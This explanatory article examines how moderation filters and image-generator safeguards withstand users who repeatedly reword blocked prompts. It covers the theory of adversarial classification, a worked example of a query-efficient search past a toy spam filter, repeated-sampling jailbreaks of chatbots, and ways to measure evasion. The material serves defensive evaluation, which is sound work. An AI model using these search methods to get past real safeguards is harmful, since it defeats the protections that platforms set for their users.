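# How text moderation filters hold up against users who keep rewording

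## What is a text filter, and what counts as getting past it?

A text filter is any automatic check that takes in a text and passes or blocks it. Online platforms and image generators use filters to enforce rules about what people may write. A marketplace might ban posts that advertise gambling, and an image generator, which makes pictures from written requests called prompts, might ban requests for sexual images of real people. These services receive text from millions of people, which is more than human reviewers can read, so operators leave most of the checking to filters. A user whose post or prompt is blocked can change a few words and send it again, and a filter that stopped the original wording may pass the fourth or fortieth version. How well a filter holds up against rewording depends a good deal on how it decides what to block and how much the user learns from each refusal.

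### Three kinds of filter

The oldest and simplest kind of text filter is the keyword list, which blocks any text containing a forbidden word or phrase. Suppose a discussion forum bans advertising for discounts and puts "discount" on its list. The filter blocks "Discount on all watches, order today", but it also blocks "Do not discount her chances of winning" and lets through "All watches at half price, order today". Both errors come from the design, because the filter matches letters rather than meaning. The forum can fix any single miss by adding a phrase, but each new phrase has innocent uses that the filter will also block.

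A moderation classifier is a model trained on texts labelled as forbidden or allowed. It converts a text into a long row of numbers, arranged so that texts of similar meaning tend to lie close together, and computes from them a score, usually between 0 and 1, for forbidden content. The operator picks a threshold *t* and blocks a text *x* whenever its score *s*(*x*) reaches *t*. The half-price advertisement would probably score high even though it contains no listed word. Because it learns from examples, a classifier misses content that those examples did not cover. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* that such filters generalise poorly to unfamiliar content and adapt badly when the operator's policy changes.

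An LLM moderator is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which the operator instructs or trains to judge whether a text breaks a policy. Instruction alone can be enough, and the operator can then change the policy by editing the instruction. For example, *AtelierEval* (2026), a test of how well people and models write image prompts, used the general-purpose model GPT-5.2 to check every prompt against a handful of categories such as violence and hate. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an Alibaba study of evasion on Chinese platforms, reports that platforms have gradually moved from trained classifiers to LLM moderators. It also found that LLM moderators often miss a meaning that writers hide in wordplay or a community's slang, even when people still understand it.

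Zhang and colleagues compared a keyword list with a classifier by attaching each in turn to Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model from 2022. They ran their collection of 6,432 prompts for forbidden pictures, generating two images per prompt, and counted a prompt as successful if an automated detector flagged at least one of its images. Averaged over 14 categories, 79.0% of prompts succeeded with no filter, 24.7% with the classifier and 11.9% with the keyword list. (The paper prints 17.0% as the classifier's average, but its figures for the 14 categories give 24.7%.) The list may have done better partly because the researchers compiled it themselves, after finding that existing lists did not cover the risks in their prompts. The results by subject are more informative. Of the prompts for trademarked logos, 62.7% got past the classifier, which was not designed to detect copyright problems,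 compared with 2.3% for the list. The classifier did slightly better than the list on political metaphors.

That experiment used unaltered prompts. When Zhang and colleagues added automated rewording, attacks that replaced the listed words got past the list but did badly against the classifier. Attacks that conveyed the subject indirectly did get past the classifier. Image services have since replaced filters of that generation, in some cases with language models that reason about the request.

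### Thresholds and the harmless majority

A filter can err by blocking a harmless text (a false positive) or by passing a forbidden one (a false negative). Lowering a classifier's threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and raising it does the opposite. As long as some harmless texts score higher than some forbidden ones, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error.

False positives can puzzle users. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a post on a Google developer forum, a programmer describes asking Google's image generator Imagen for a close-up of a man named John Smith with short brown hair and a sharp suit. The programmer had chosen a setting named "block_only_high" but still got only a numerical error code. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* list that code for prompts requesting photorealistic celebrities, so the name probably triggered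 the filter.

One such block is a nuisance, but on a large service wrongful blocks can far outnumber correct ones, because nearly all prompts are harmless. If a service receives 10 million prompts a day and 0.1% of them ask for something forbidden, it receives 10,000 forbidden prompts and 9,990,000 harmless ones. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless prompts produces 99,900 wrongful blocks a day. Even if it also caught every forbidden prompt, about ten of every eleven blocks would be wrongful.

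Now suppose the filter catches 95% of the forbidden prompts and blocks 1% of the harmless ones, and the operator lowers the threshold until it catches 99% and blocks 2%. The change stops 400 more forbidden prompts a day, but it also blocks another 99,900 harmless ones, or about 250 for each additional catch. These rates are invented, and a better classifier would block fewer harmless prompts per additional catch, but users who send harmless prompts would still far outnumber those who send forbidden ones.

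In the *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card*, OpenAI (2025) reported how well its safeguards worked on the image generator it built into ChatGPT that March. Outside testers had tried to get around the safeguards, and OpenAI replayed thousands of their conversations as an automated test. With blocking of prompts and pictures alone, the system avoided forbidden output in 95.5% of cases. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well raised that to 97.1%, which cut forbidden output by about a third. But the share of permissible requests that the system fulfilled fell from 94.1% to 85.6%, so wrongful refusals more than doubled. The requests came from adversarial sessions, so ordinary users presumably meet fewer wrongful refusals.

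Operators also have commercial and editorial reasons not to tighten their filters. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, written by OpenAI's head of model behaviour in the week of that launch, described a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise approach aimed at real-world harm. An operator who accepts that reasoning also accepts some false negatives, which persistent users look for.

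### One request through an image service

On a discussion forum, the text filter may be the only check. An image service has more checks and may also change the user's words. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* uses a harmless prompt as its example, "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline".

A text filter checks the prompt before the image model receives it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* explains that in the company's current generator, an LLM moderator does this check and blocks the request if it breaks policy.

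A language model then rewrites the prompt. In Microsoft's example, it expands the six words about Seattle into a paragraph with a sunset, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier in the distance. The example uses DALL-E 3, a 2023 OpenAI model that Microsoft retired on March 4, 2026, but the practice continues. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers notes that the main model revises the prompt automatically and that the developer can read the result. Rewriting is mostly meant to improve the picture, but it can also serve safety. According to OpenAI's *DALL E 3 System Card*, ChatGPT removed the names of public figures from DALL-E 3 prompts and described branded objects in generic terms. This supplemented the keyword lists that OpenAI maintained.

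The order of these steps varies. Microsoft's service rewrote the prompt before running the text filter, so the filter examined words the user had not written. OpenAI runs a further check on all text and images that go into the generator, which presumably means the revised prompt. Rewriting is also partly random, so the same prompt can produce different revised texts and pictures each time.

The image check is a classifier that inspects the generated picture before the user sees it. Operators use both the prompt check and the image check because each catches things the other misses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. Of the 685 violating images, the prompt check alone caught 77.2%, the image check alone caught 87.3%, and the two together caught 96.1%.

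### The two conditions of evasion

Evasion means rewording a forbidden text so that it passes the filter and keeps its meaning. Suppose the forum that bans advertising for discounts blocks a seller's advertisement. Rewording it as "All watches at half price, order today" is evasion, because the new version passes the keyword list and still brings in customers. "Watches are a fine invention" also passes, but it isn't evasion because it doesn't tell readers that anything is for sale. An advertisement scrambled until neither the filter nor the customers can understand it passes too, but it isn't evasion because its meaning is lost.

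Jian and colleagues score each reworded text by multiplying two values, *b* and *c*. The value *b* is 1 if the moderator passes the text and 0 if not, and *c* is a grade for how recognisable the original intent remains. A rewording that passes only because it has lost its harmful meaning therefore scores zero. The person or model that assigns *c* is the judge, and a lenient judge makes any filter look weaker than it is.

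On an image service, a reworded prompt succeeds only if the generator still draws the forbidden subject, even if a person wouldn't understand the prompt, so the tester has to look at the picture. Suppose a service forbids pictures of bicycles. The prompt "something to ride on a Sunday" passes the filter, and a person could well guess what the user has in mind, but the generator draws a horse. Conversely, a string of letters that means nothing to a person may still lead a generator to draw the forbidden subject.

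OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5 show how much this matters. The company ran test prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures on GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of its two new models. Of those prompts, 77.0% ended in a harmless picture, 21.9% in a block and 1.09% in a forbidden picture on the screen. A tester who counted every returned picture as an evasion would have reported a success rate of about 78% instead of about 1%. The low figure also reflects the image check, which can block a forbidden picture even after the prompt has passed the text filter.

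### What an attacker sees and spends

Each submission to a filter or service is a query, and the answers differ in how much they reveal. A score is the most informative, because it shows whether a new wording came closer to passing. A plain pass or block reveals less. A picture that fails to appear reveals the least, because the user can't tell which gate stopped it or whether the service malfunctioned.

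Google's Imagen has been discontinued; Firebase's *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* gave August 17, 2026 as the earliest shutdown date. It offered developers nearly the whole range of feedback. If a prompt failed the check, the developer got an error message advising, "Try rephrasing the prompt." If the image check blocked two of four pictures, the developer by default received the other two without an explanation. One optional setting added codes for the reason, most of which also showed whether the prompt or the picture was at fault. Another setting returned scores for categories such as violence, rounded to one decimal place, although Google Cloud withheld the scores of some sensitive filters and of any picture it had blocked.

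Services differ in how much they reveal about where a request was stopped. For the Gemini models that replace Imagen, Google Cloud distinguishes between a refusal by the model, a blocked prompt and a blocked picture. Microsoft uses the same error code for blocked prompts and blocked pictures.

An attacker's query budget is the largest number of queries they can or will send. Microsoft limits it by rejecting requests that exceed its rate limit. Money matters less, at least where the operator bills only for what it delivers. Google Cloud did not charge for blocked Imagen pictures, so the developer lost little but time on those failures. Accounts are a scarcer resource. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify its identity before it can use the image models through the API, and it suspends accounts in some cases of continuing misuse.

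### Searching and copying

An adaptive attacker searches for wording that gets past a filter, changing each attempt based on the filter's last decision. The number of queries until the first success measures how hard the filter made that search. Many other users get past the filter by copying wording that somebody else has found. If one person uses 200 queries to find a phrase and passes it to 1,000 others, the search averages a fifth of a query per copier, and each copier may need only one query of their own.

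Jian and colleagues designed their test around wording that people can reuse. They started from 5,002 real posts that had slipped past moderation until users reported them, and sorted these into 229 groups with similar intent and similar disguises. Their program then refined one rewording strategy for each group, keeping a change only if it raised the group's average score, so a change that helped only one post counted for little. Other researchers let an attack work on one text at a time, which is closer to the situation of a single user with one request.

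Defences affect searchers and copiers differently. A cap on queries per account hampers searchers but hardly affects copiers, who need very few queries. Blocking a phrase once it has spread stops the copiers and makes the searchers look for another. A frozen filter, whose list, weights and threshold nobody updates, never starts blocking a phrase that has spread, so a phrase that gets past it once can go on working for everyone who learns of it.

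## Why does trial and error find a way past a text filter?

The theory of evasion began with email spam. Early spam filters worked well until spammers learned to disguise their messages. Each time the filters' makers caught up, the spammers changed the disguise. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modeled this contest as a mathematical game, an approach that a later paper, *Adversarial classification* (2018), calls pioneering.

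### Spam as a game

In the game, the filter's operator gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones, most of all from blocking legitimate mail. The spammer earns a fixed amount for every spam message that passes but loses some of it with each change to the wording, because a changed message sells less. The spammer's best plan is to find the version that passes with the smallest loss and to send it only if that loss is less than the fixed amount.

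Game theorists would normally look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side has reason to abandon. Computing one is infeasible for a realistic number of words, so Dalvi and colleagues had the players take turns, each replying to the other's last move. They also assumed that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter exactly.

The test used 2,893 emails from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. The filter was naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each word separately. The spammer had full knowledge of the filter, so needed no queries, and could change up to 20 words per message. A message counted as a success if it passed the filter, and no judge checked whether it would still sell anything. Without any disguise, 94 of the 481 spam messages passed. All 481 passed when the spammer could add innocent words, and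 408 passed when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms.

Dalvi and colleagues then rebuilt the filter to account for the spammer's best move. The new filter missed 93 of the messages with added words, about as many as the old one had missed when the messages were undisguised. It missed 164 of the messages with synonyms. Synonyms may be harder to counter because they replace the suspicious words, while added words leave them in place.

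When the researchers ran the game with added words for many rounds, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Each retraining made the spammer's favourite innocent words count as suspicious, so the spammer dropped them. Because those words were then gone from the spam, the next retraining made them count as innocent again.

### A toy spam filter

Few users know a filter's weights, but they can infer a lot about them from which messages it blocks. Suppose a forum's filter assigns points to each word, adds them up and blocks any message that reaches 4.0. A seller wants to post "Buy discount watches online today". The table gives invented points for each word and for four alternatives.

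| Original word | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| buy (1.5) | order (1.4), get (1.2), find (0.8), choose (0.6) |
| discount (3.0) | cheap (2.7), bargain (2.5), reduced (1.6), affordable (1.2) |
| watches (0.8) | tickers (1.0), wristwatches (0.9), timepieces (0.7), chronometers (0.5) |
| online (1.2) | digitally (1.0), electronically (0.9), remotely (0.8), here (0.4) |
| today (1.5) | now (1.9), immediately (1.7), tonight (1.1), soon (0.9) |

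The original message scores 8.0, so the filter blocks it. With five options for each of five words, the message has 3,125 versions, and only five pass. A seller who tried versions at random would succeed about once in 625 attempts.

If the filter returns its score, the seller can search far more efficiently. The filter adds up points for each word, so swapping one word changes the score by the same amount whatever the other words are. The seller only needs to score the original and the 20 versions that differ from it by one word. Combining the lowest-scoring option for each word gives "Choose affordable chronometers here soon", which scores 3.6 and passes on the 22nd query. The seller might prefer to keep "watches", which more customers would recognise, and that version also passes, with a score of 3.9.

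Now suppose the filter returns only pass or block. All 20 single-word changes are blocked, because even the best of them lowers the score only to 6.2. The seller can't tell that "affordable" helped a great deal and "cheap" hardly at all. Scores rounded to one decimal place, like those Google Cloud offered for Imagen, fall somewhere in between, because they show large improvements but not small ones.

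The seller learns more from a pass or block when the message's score is close to the threshold. When the seller changes "soon" to "tonight" in the passing message that scores 3.9, the score rises to 4.1 and the filter blocks the message. The seller now knows that "tonight" adds more points than "soon", without ever seeing a score.

### The cheapest message that passes

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek criticised Dalvi and colleagues for assuming that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, and built a theory around pass-or-block answers instead. Their attacker starts with one blocked message and one passing message, and can submit any other message to see whether it passes.

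The theory needs a measure of how much a rewording costs the attacker. Let *x*ᵃ be the message the attacker would most like to send, described by a list of *n* features, such as whether each word in a dictionary is present. The cost of sending *x* instead is

*a*(*x*) = Σ *aᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*ᵃ|,

where *aᵢ* is the price of changing feature *i*. For the watch seller, removing the product's name would cost more than removing "today". The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest *a*(*x*) among all messages that pass. If every replaced word in the toy example costs 1, this minimum is 4, and the version that keeps "watches" achieves it.

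Lowd and Meek call a class of filters "ACRE learnable" (for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some procedure can find a minimal-cost passing message for every filter in the class with a polynomial number of queries. This means the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features and of the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages, so it can't double with every added feature. A weaker version accepts any passing message whose cost is within a factor *k* of the minimum.

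Their main results concern linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the products and compare the sum with a threshold. The toy filter and naive Bayes are both linear. If the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like with polynomially many queries. If each feature is a word that is either present or absent, and every change has the same cost, the attacker can achieve a cost at most twice the minimum.

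When a filter checks only which words are present or absent, it can be very hard even to find out whether a given word ever affects the decision. Lowd and Meek proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The attacker doesn't need the answer, because finding one message that passes and stays close to what they wanted to say takes less knowledge than reconstructing the filter.

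The proofs assume that the attacker knows which features the filter uses, that they can submit any combination of features, and that the filter doesn't change or give random answers. The result fails without the restriction to linear classifiers. Lowd and Meek give the example of a filter that passes only two messages. An attacker who knows the worse of the two can find the better one only by luck or by trying an exponential number of messages. But a forum couldn't use such a filter, because it would block nearly everything its members wrote.

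Lowd and Meek also simulated the attack on two linear spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Both filters wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. The attacker could change words from a list of 23,000 or from one of two lists of 1,000, and the search ran until it could no longer reduce the number of changes. The researchers ran it 1,000 times for each filter and list. They measured success by comparing the number of changed words with the minimum needed, again with no human judge. The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and list, and the longest run took about 6.5 million. More than half of the runs ended within 17% of the minimum number of changes. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other in which the search never found a starting point.

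Typing 9,000 messages by hand is impractical, but the search used some of those queries to get close to the minimum, and a user who only wants a message to pass can skip that. Lowd and Meek also say that they designed their method to be easy to analyse, and that knowledge of the subject could cut the number of queries considerably.

### Beyond straight boundaries

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) extended the theory to filters whose blocked or passing region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not in a ring. A linear classifier has a flat boundary, so the regions on both sides are convex.

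Mapping the whole boundary of a general convex region can take exponentially many queries. Nelson and colleagues showed that an attacker can find a passing message close to the minimum cost without mapping it, provided that the cost is a weighted sum of the changes, as in Lowd and Meek's formula. When the blocked region is convex, one of the lowest-cost ways out always changes a single feature, so the attacker has only two directions to test for each feature. With 100 features and a minimum cost initially known to within a factor of 1,024, their basic method needs at most 800 queries to find a passing message with at most twice the minimum cost.

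The number of queries needed depends heavily on how the attacker measures a message's distance from the preferred one. If the attacker uses straight-line distance, the shortest way out of a convex blocked region can lie in any direction. Nelson and colleagues proved that every method then needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. For the same 100 features and the same factor of two, their formula gives at least 1.3 million queries.

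A polynomial number of queries can also be impractical. When the passing region is the convex one, the number of queries their method needs grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features. For 100 features, that is on the order of ten billion queries, ignoring constant factors.

None of these results covers a modern neural filter. A moderation classifier computes a row of numbers from all the words in a text together, so an attacker can choose the words but can't set the numbers one at a time. The blocked texts may also form many scattered regions rather than one convex region, and an LLM moderator may give different answers to the same text. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge several of these gaps. They note that an attacker may see only noisy answers, may not know the features, and must submit real emails rather than arbitrary points in a mathematical space. They assume a fixed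 filter and leave open what happens if it learns from the queries.

The cost formula also fits language poorly because it adds up the costs of separate swaps, and two swaps that each preserve a sentence's meaning may together destroy it. So we can't tell from the theorems how hard a neural filter is to evade, and the evidence has to come from the measured curves in "How many attempts do text moderation classifiers withstand?".

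### How long until one attempt succeeds?

A simpler model makes no assumptions about how the filter works. Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of passing with its meaning intact, whatever happened before. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success by attempt *n* is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At *p* = 0.05, a filter stops 95% of attempts, but half of all attackers succeed by attempt 14 and 90% by attempt 45. To keep an attacker out, the filter has to block every attempt, and the chance of that shrinks by 5% with each one.

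If the filter always gives the same answer to the same text, resending that text achieves nothing. The chance in the model then comes from the attacker's choice of a new wording and, on an image service, also from the generator's randomness.

Real targets (the forbidden messages or pictures that attackers want) are not all equally hard. Suppose that *p* varies between targets but still averages 0.05, and that it follows a Beta(1,19) distribution. This distribution has the density 19(1 − *p*)¹⁸, so most targets have a small *p* and a few have a large one. Averaging the chance of *n* failures over all targets gives the share still blocked:

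∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ · 19(1 − *p*)¹⁸ d*p* = 19/(19 + *n*).

Half of the targets have now fallen by attempt 19, but reaching 90% takes 171 attempts instead of 45.

| Attempts | Evaded, if *p* is 0.05 for every target | Evaded, if *p* varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 14 | 51.2% | 42.4% |
| 19 | 62.3% | 50.0% |
| 45 | 90.1% | 70.3% |
| 171 | 99.98% | 90.0% |

The evasion curve rises steeply at first because early attempts get past the easy targets. The remaining targets are harder, so later attempts succeed less often. The first attempt succeeds against 1 in 20 targets. Among targets that have survived 19 attempts, the next attempt succeeds against 1 in 39, and among those that have survived 171, it succeeds against 1 in 191. If *p* is the same for every target, the success rate stays at 1 in 20. The curve levels off below 100% if some targets have a *p* of zero, however many attempts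 the attacker makes.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in data published in 2024 by other researchers, who had repeatedly tried to get chatbots to comply with 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt failed shrank exponentially as attempts increased, as the formula with one *p* predicts. Averaged over all requests, it shrank only as a power law, which is much slower. The paper proves that such a power law appears when enough requests have a *p* close to zero. In the Beta(1,19) example, once the number of attempts is large, doubling it roughly halves the share of requests still blocked.

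Llama 3 8B, one of the models tested, had no long tail. The attackers had broken through on every request within their budget, so no very hard requests were left to slow the average. Developers have since replaced these chatbots with newer models, and the tests measured chatbot refusals rather than blocks by a text filter. But the link between hard targets and a long tail is arithmetic, so it applies to text filters too.

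An adaptive attacker violates the model's assumption that attempts are independent. In the toy filter, which is an extreme case, a seller who sees scores fails 21 times in a row and then succeeds for certain, while a seller who picks versions at random has about a 3.5% chance of success within 22 queries. If *pᵢ* is the chance of success on attempt *i*, given that all earlier attempts failed, the chance of success by attempt *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*). Useful feedback raises the later chances, but they can also fall, for instance when an attacker keeps trying small variations on an idea that the filter already catches.

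### Many wordings for one meaning

An attacker has a chance because the filter and the reader process the same text differently, so a word swap that barely affects the reader can change the filter's score a lot. In the toy example, customers take "discount" and "affordable" as much the same offer, but the filter gives them 3.0 and 1.2 points. Dalvi and colleagues based their synonym test on this weakness, noting that naive Bayes scores words "independent of their actual meaning".

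A 20-word message with five options for each word has about 95 trillion versions. Suppose that only one version in a million keeps the meaning, and that the filter blocks 99.99% of those. About 9,500 versions would still get through with the meaning intact, and the attacker needs only one. The operator could stop them by blocking far more text, but most text is harmless, and more of it would be blocked too.

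A moderation classifier's training examples are mostly wordings that people have already used, so an attacker who rewords a message can make it less like the text the classifier was trained on. Human readers have less trouble with new wordings because they know the situation. If a member who has advertised watches every Friday posts "Same again this week, a little less than last time", regular customers know what is for sale even though the post doesn't mention watches.

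A text filter can also be mismatched with an image generator. The generator was trained to connect words with pictures, while the filter was trained to separate forbidden texts from allowed ones. Since neither was trained to match the other, they can easily interpret an unusual wording differently.

### Would understanding meaning be enough?

The objection that all this describes bad filters is partly right. A filter that understood meaning would treat "discount" and "affordable" alike, so swapping the words would gain the attacker nothing. If the filter interpreted every text exactly as the reader does, and blocked whatever the reader would recognise as forbidden, evasion as defined here would be impossible.

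Such a filter would be hard to build because it would need the knowledge of every audience, including the regular customers who understand the Friday post. Skill with language can't recover information that isn't in the text. The Alibaba study found that even LLM moderators fall short of human readers. Some texts also have both an innocent meaning and a forbidden one. For example, "Are the watches still half price?" may be a customer's question or an advertisement posed as one. A filter that detects both meanings still has to pass or block the post, and some of its decisions will be wrong.

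On an image service, the filter would also need about as much computing as the generator. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that a filter much faster than the model it protects can miss a forbidden request. The request is hidden in a cryptographic puzzle that takes a known amount of computing to solve, so the model has time to recover it and the filter does not. The filter can barely distinguish the disguised prompt from an ordinary one. The result assumes that the puzzle is as hard to solve as cryptographers believe, and it concerns a language model constructed for the proof. It doesn't rule out an effective filter that uses about as much computing as the model, and it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would find such a disguise.

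Better understanding still slows evasion. If it cut *p* from 0.05 to 0.005 for every target, it would take 139 attempts instead of 14 for half of all attackers to succeed. How much this protects a service depends on how much time and money each attempt takes and how many attempts the service allows, which "What slows evasion, and what does it cost?" covers.

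## How is the speed of evasion measured, and when do the figures mislead?

A tester can calculate the success rate of a single attack in several ways, and the results may differ by a factor of eight. Suppose an image service forbids pictures of bicycles, and a tester tries to obtain ten different ones, such as a bicycle outside a shop or on a bridge. The tester writes five prompts for each target and submits every prompt four times, since the generator is partly random. Of the 200 attempts, 12 (6%) produce a bicycle. Those 12 come from eight of the 50 prompts (16%) and cover five of the ten targets (50%).

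| Attack success rate | Successes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 12 of 200 | 6% |
| Per prompt | 8 of 50 | 16% |
| Per target | 5 of 10 | 50% |

All three rates are correct. An operator who wants to know how much forbidden traffic gets through needs the rate per attempt. The rate per target better predicts whether a persistent user will eventually get a picture. The rate per prompt is the share of wordings that work at all, which matters when users copy prompts.

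Researchers often report an attack success rate without specifying which rate they mean. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that the term suggests a share of attacks, while researchers usually report a share of goals (called targets here). They also found that many papers define the rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code.

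### From one rate to a curve

A rate per target means little without the query budget. The evasion curve gives the rate for every budget *b*:

*E*(*b*) = (targets evaded within *b* queries) / (all targets).

The success rate at a fixed query budget is one point on this curve. In *TextHacker*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran five automated attacks on a classifier that sorts news articles by topic, each with a budget of about 2,000 queries per article. The attacks succeeded, meaning the classifier assigned a wrong topic, on 40.5% to 63.2% of articles. The two attacks that could see the classifier's scores did worst, although scores carry more information than labels. A success rate therefore depends on both the filter and the attack, and a poor attack makes the filter look strong. The classifier used BERT, a 2018 language model that developers have long since surpassed, but the same problem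 applies to newer models.

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) noted that researchers had no established protocol for such tests. The paper set no limit on queries, so that the defences would face the hardest conditions. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks that get chatbots to answer harmful requests, recommends publishing a curve of success against the budget.

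### Targets that never fall

Suppose a tester attacks 100 targets, with a limit of 60 queries for each. The tester succeeds on 60 targets, after 20 queries on average, and fails on the other 40. Someone who averages over only the successes will report that evasion takes 20 queries. But the tester also used 60 queries on each failure, and those count because no attacker knows in advance which attacks will succeed. The total is 60 × 20 + 40 × 60 = 3,600 queries for 60 successes, or 60 queries per success.

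Researchers who test optimisation software count the same way. *Benchmarking Evolutionary Algorithms For Single Objective Real-valued Constrained Optimization* (2018) defines a program's average runtime as its total evaluations, including those from failed runs, divided by the number of successful runs.

Statisticians call the 40 surviving targets censored, because testing ended before evasion succeeded. The tester knows only that each would have taken more than 60 queries. A survival curve keeps these targets in the calculation. It plots the share of targets that survive *b* queries, *S*(*b*) = 1 − *E*(*b*).

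A survival curve plots the share of targets that have not yet fallen after each query. Suppose that, out of 100 targets, 30 fall at query 5, another 20 at query 25 and another 10 at query 55, an average of 20 queries for those that fell. The curve starts at 100% and drops to 70% at query 5, 50% at query 25 and 40% at query 55. Half of the targets have fallen by query 25, however many more queries the last 40 would have needed. The curve also shows how many targets would have fallen with a smaller query budget.

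| Budget per target | Targets evaded | Mean queries among successes | Total queries | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 5 | 500 | 17 |
| 25 | 50 | 13 | 1,900 | 38 |
| 60 | 60 | 20 | 3,600 | 60 |

The filter and the attacker are the same in every row. An attacker who gives up early makes fewer attempts per success but succeeds on fewer targets, so a report of attempts per success should also include the limit on attempts per target.

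The area under the survival curve up to the budget is the average number of queries spent per target, 36 here. Statisticians call this average the restricted mean survival time. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports it for AI agents that could act for up to 20 steps.

Budgets may be unequal in practice, for instance because the service suspends some of the tester's accounts. The Kaplan–Meier method handles this by considering, at each query number, only the targets still under attack:

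*S*(*b*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*), over all *i* ≤ *b*,

where *nᵢ* is the number of targets under attack just before query *i* and *dᵢ* is the number that fall at it. Suppose that suspensions end the attack on 25 of the 50 targets still standing at query 30, and that five of the other 25 fall at query 55. A simple count gives 55 evaded targets out of 100. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 60%, because 0.5 × (1 − 5/25) = 0.4 of the targets remain standing. The method assumes that the suspended targets were neither easier nor harder than the rest, which is doubtful if the service suspends the accounts that are getting close.

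Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, apply survival analysis to the number of replies a language model gives before an unsafe one. They point out that a test of practical size may never reveal a rare failure. For example, a target that fails on one attempt in 100 has a 55% chance of showing no failures in 60 independent attempts. They also warn that the usual estimates of a failure probability become invalid when an attacker keeps modifying the prompt, although the number of attempts until the first failure is still well defined.

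### How a small budget makes a filter look robust

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured how much the budget matters for models that score texts, as moderation classifiers do. They tested other models of this kind, including retrievers, which search engines use to find passages relevant to a query. One retriever had ordinary training and another had adversarial training, which adds manipulated texts to the training examples.

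An automated program made small edits to irrelevant passages, and an attack succeeded if the edited passage ranked first in the search results. The program's smaller search for edits allowed 128 rounds with up to 64 candidate texts each, or up to about 8,200 scores per passage. The larger one allowed 512 rounds with up to 256 candidates each, or up to about 131,000 scores. The percentages below are consistent with a total of 291 passages.

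| Retriever | Success with the smaller search | Success with the larger search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Adversarial training | 9.28% | 78.01% |

Adversarial training cut the success rate by about seven-eighths when measured with the smaller search, but by only about a fifth when the search had 16 times the budget. A tester who ran only the smaller search would have greatly overrated the defence.

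Adversarial training still slowed the attack considerably in the larger search. The attack took 263 rounds on average against the adversarially trained retriever, compared with 63 against the ordinary one. The figure of 263 is too low, because 22% of the attacks on the trained retriever were still unsuccessful when the search ended, and Tamber and colleagues counted each of these as 512 rounds.

The edited passages tended to be nonsense, and they only had to rank highly to count as successes. The experiment therefore doesn't measure evasion that preserves meaning, and an attacker who has to stay intelligible would presumably need more queries.

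### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

Instead of searching, many testers collect reworded texts in advance and run each one through the filter once. A fixed set is easy to run and repeat, which makes it useful for comparing two versions of a filter, but its texts don't change in response to the filter's decisions. In the toy spam filter, a seller who adapted to the scores did far better than one who picked versions at random.

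A fixed test set also covers only the disguises its compilers knew about. Tamber and colleagues trained a reranker, a model that re-sorts search results, on texts with irrelevant insertions. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised the passage's score in 21.1% of tests before this training and in 0.2% after it. Testing only with inserted sentences would have made the defence look almost perfect, but the small edits from the retriever experiment still succeeded on 96.2% of irrelevant passages, compared with 94.2% before the training.

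The bias can go the other way when a set contains only texts that have already got past a filter, like the user-reported posts that Jian and colleagues collected. The filter that missed those posts will look worse on them than on fresh attempts. Once the operator has trained the filter on those posts, it will probably look better on them than on fresh attempts.

### Several draws from one prompt

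When a system's output is partly random, repeating a prompt raises the success rate even if the attacker learns nothing. Zhang and colleagues generated two pictures per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if their detector flagged either one, so their rates aren't comparable with rates for single pictures.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a much larger mismatch in a 2023 comparison of two attacks on Llama 2, a chatbot model from that year. One attack succeeded on 89% of requests and the other on 31%, but the first could pick the most promising of 392 replies to each request, while the second got only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 replies.

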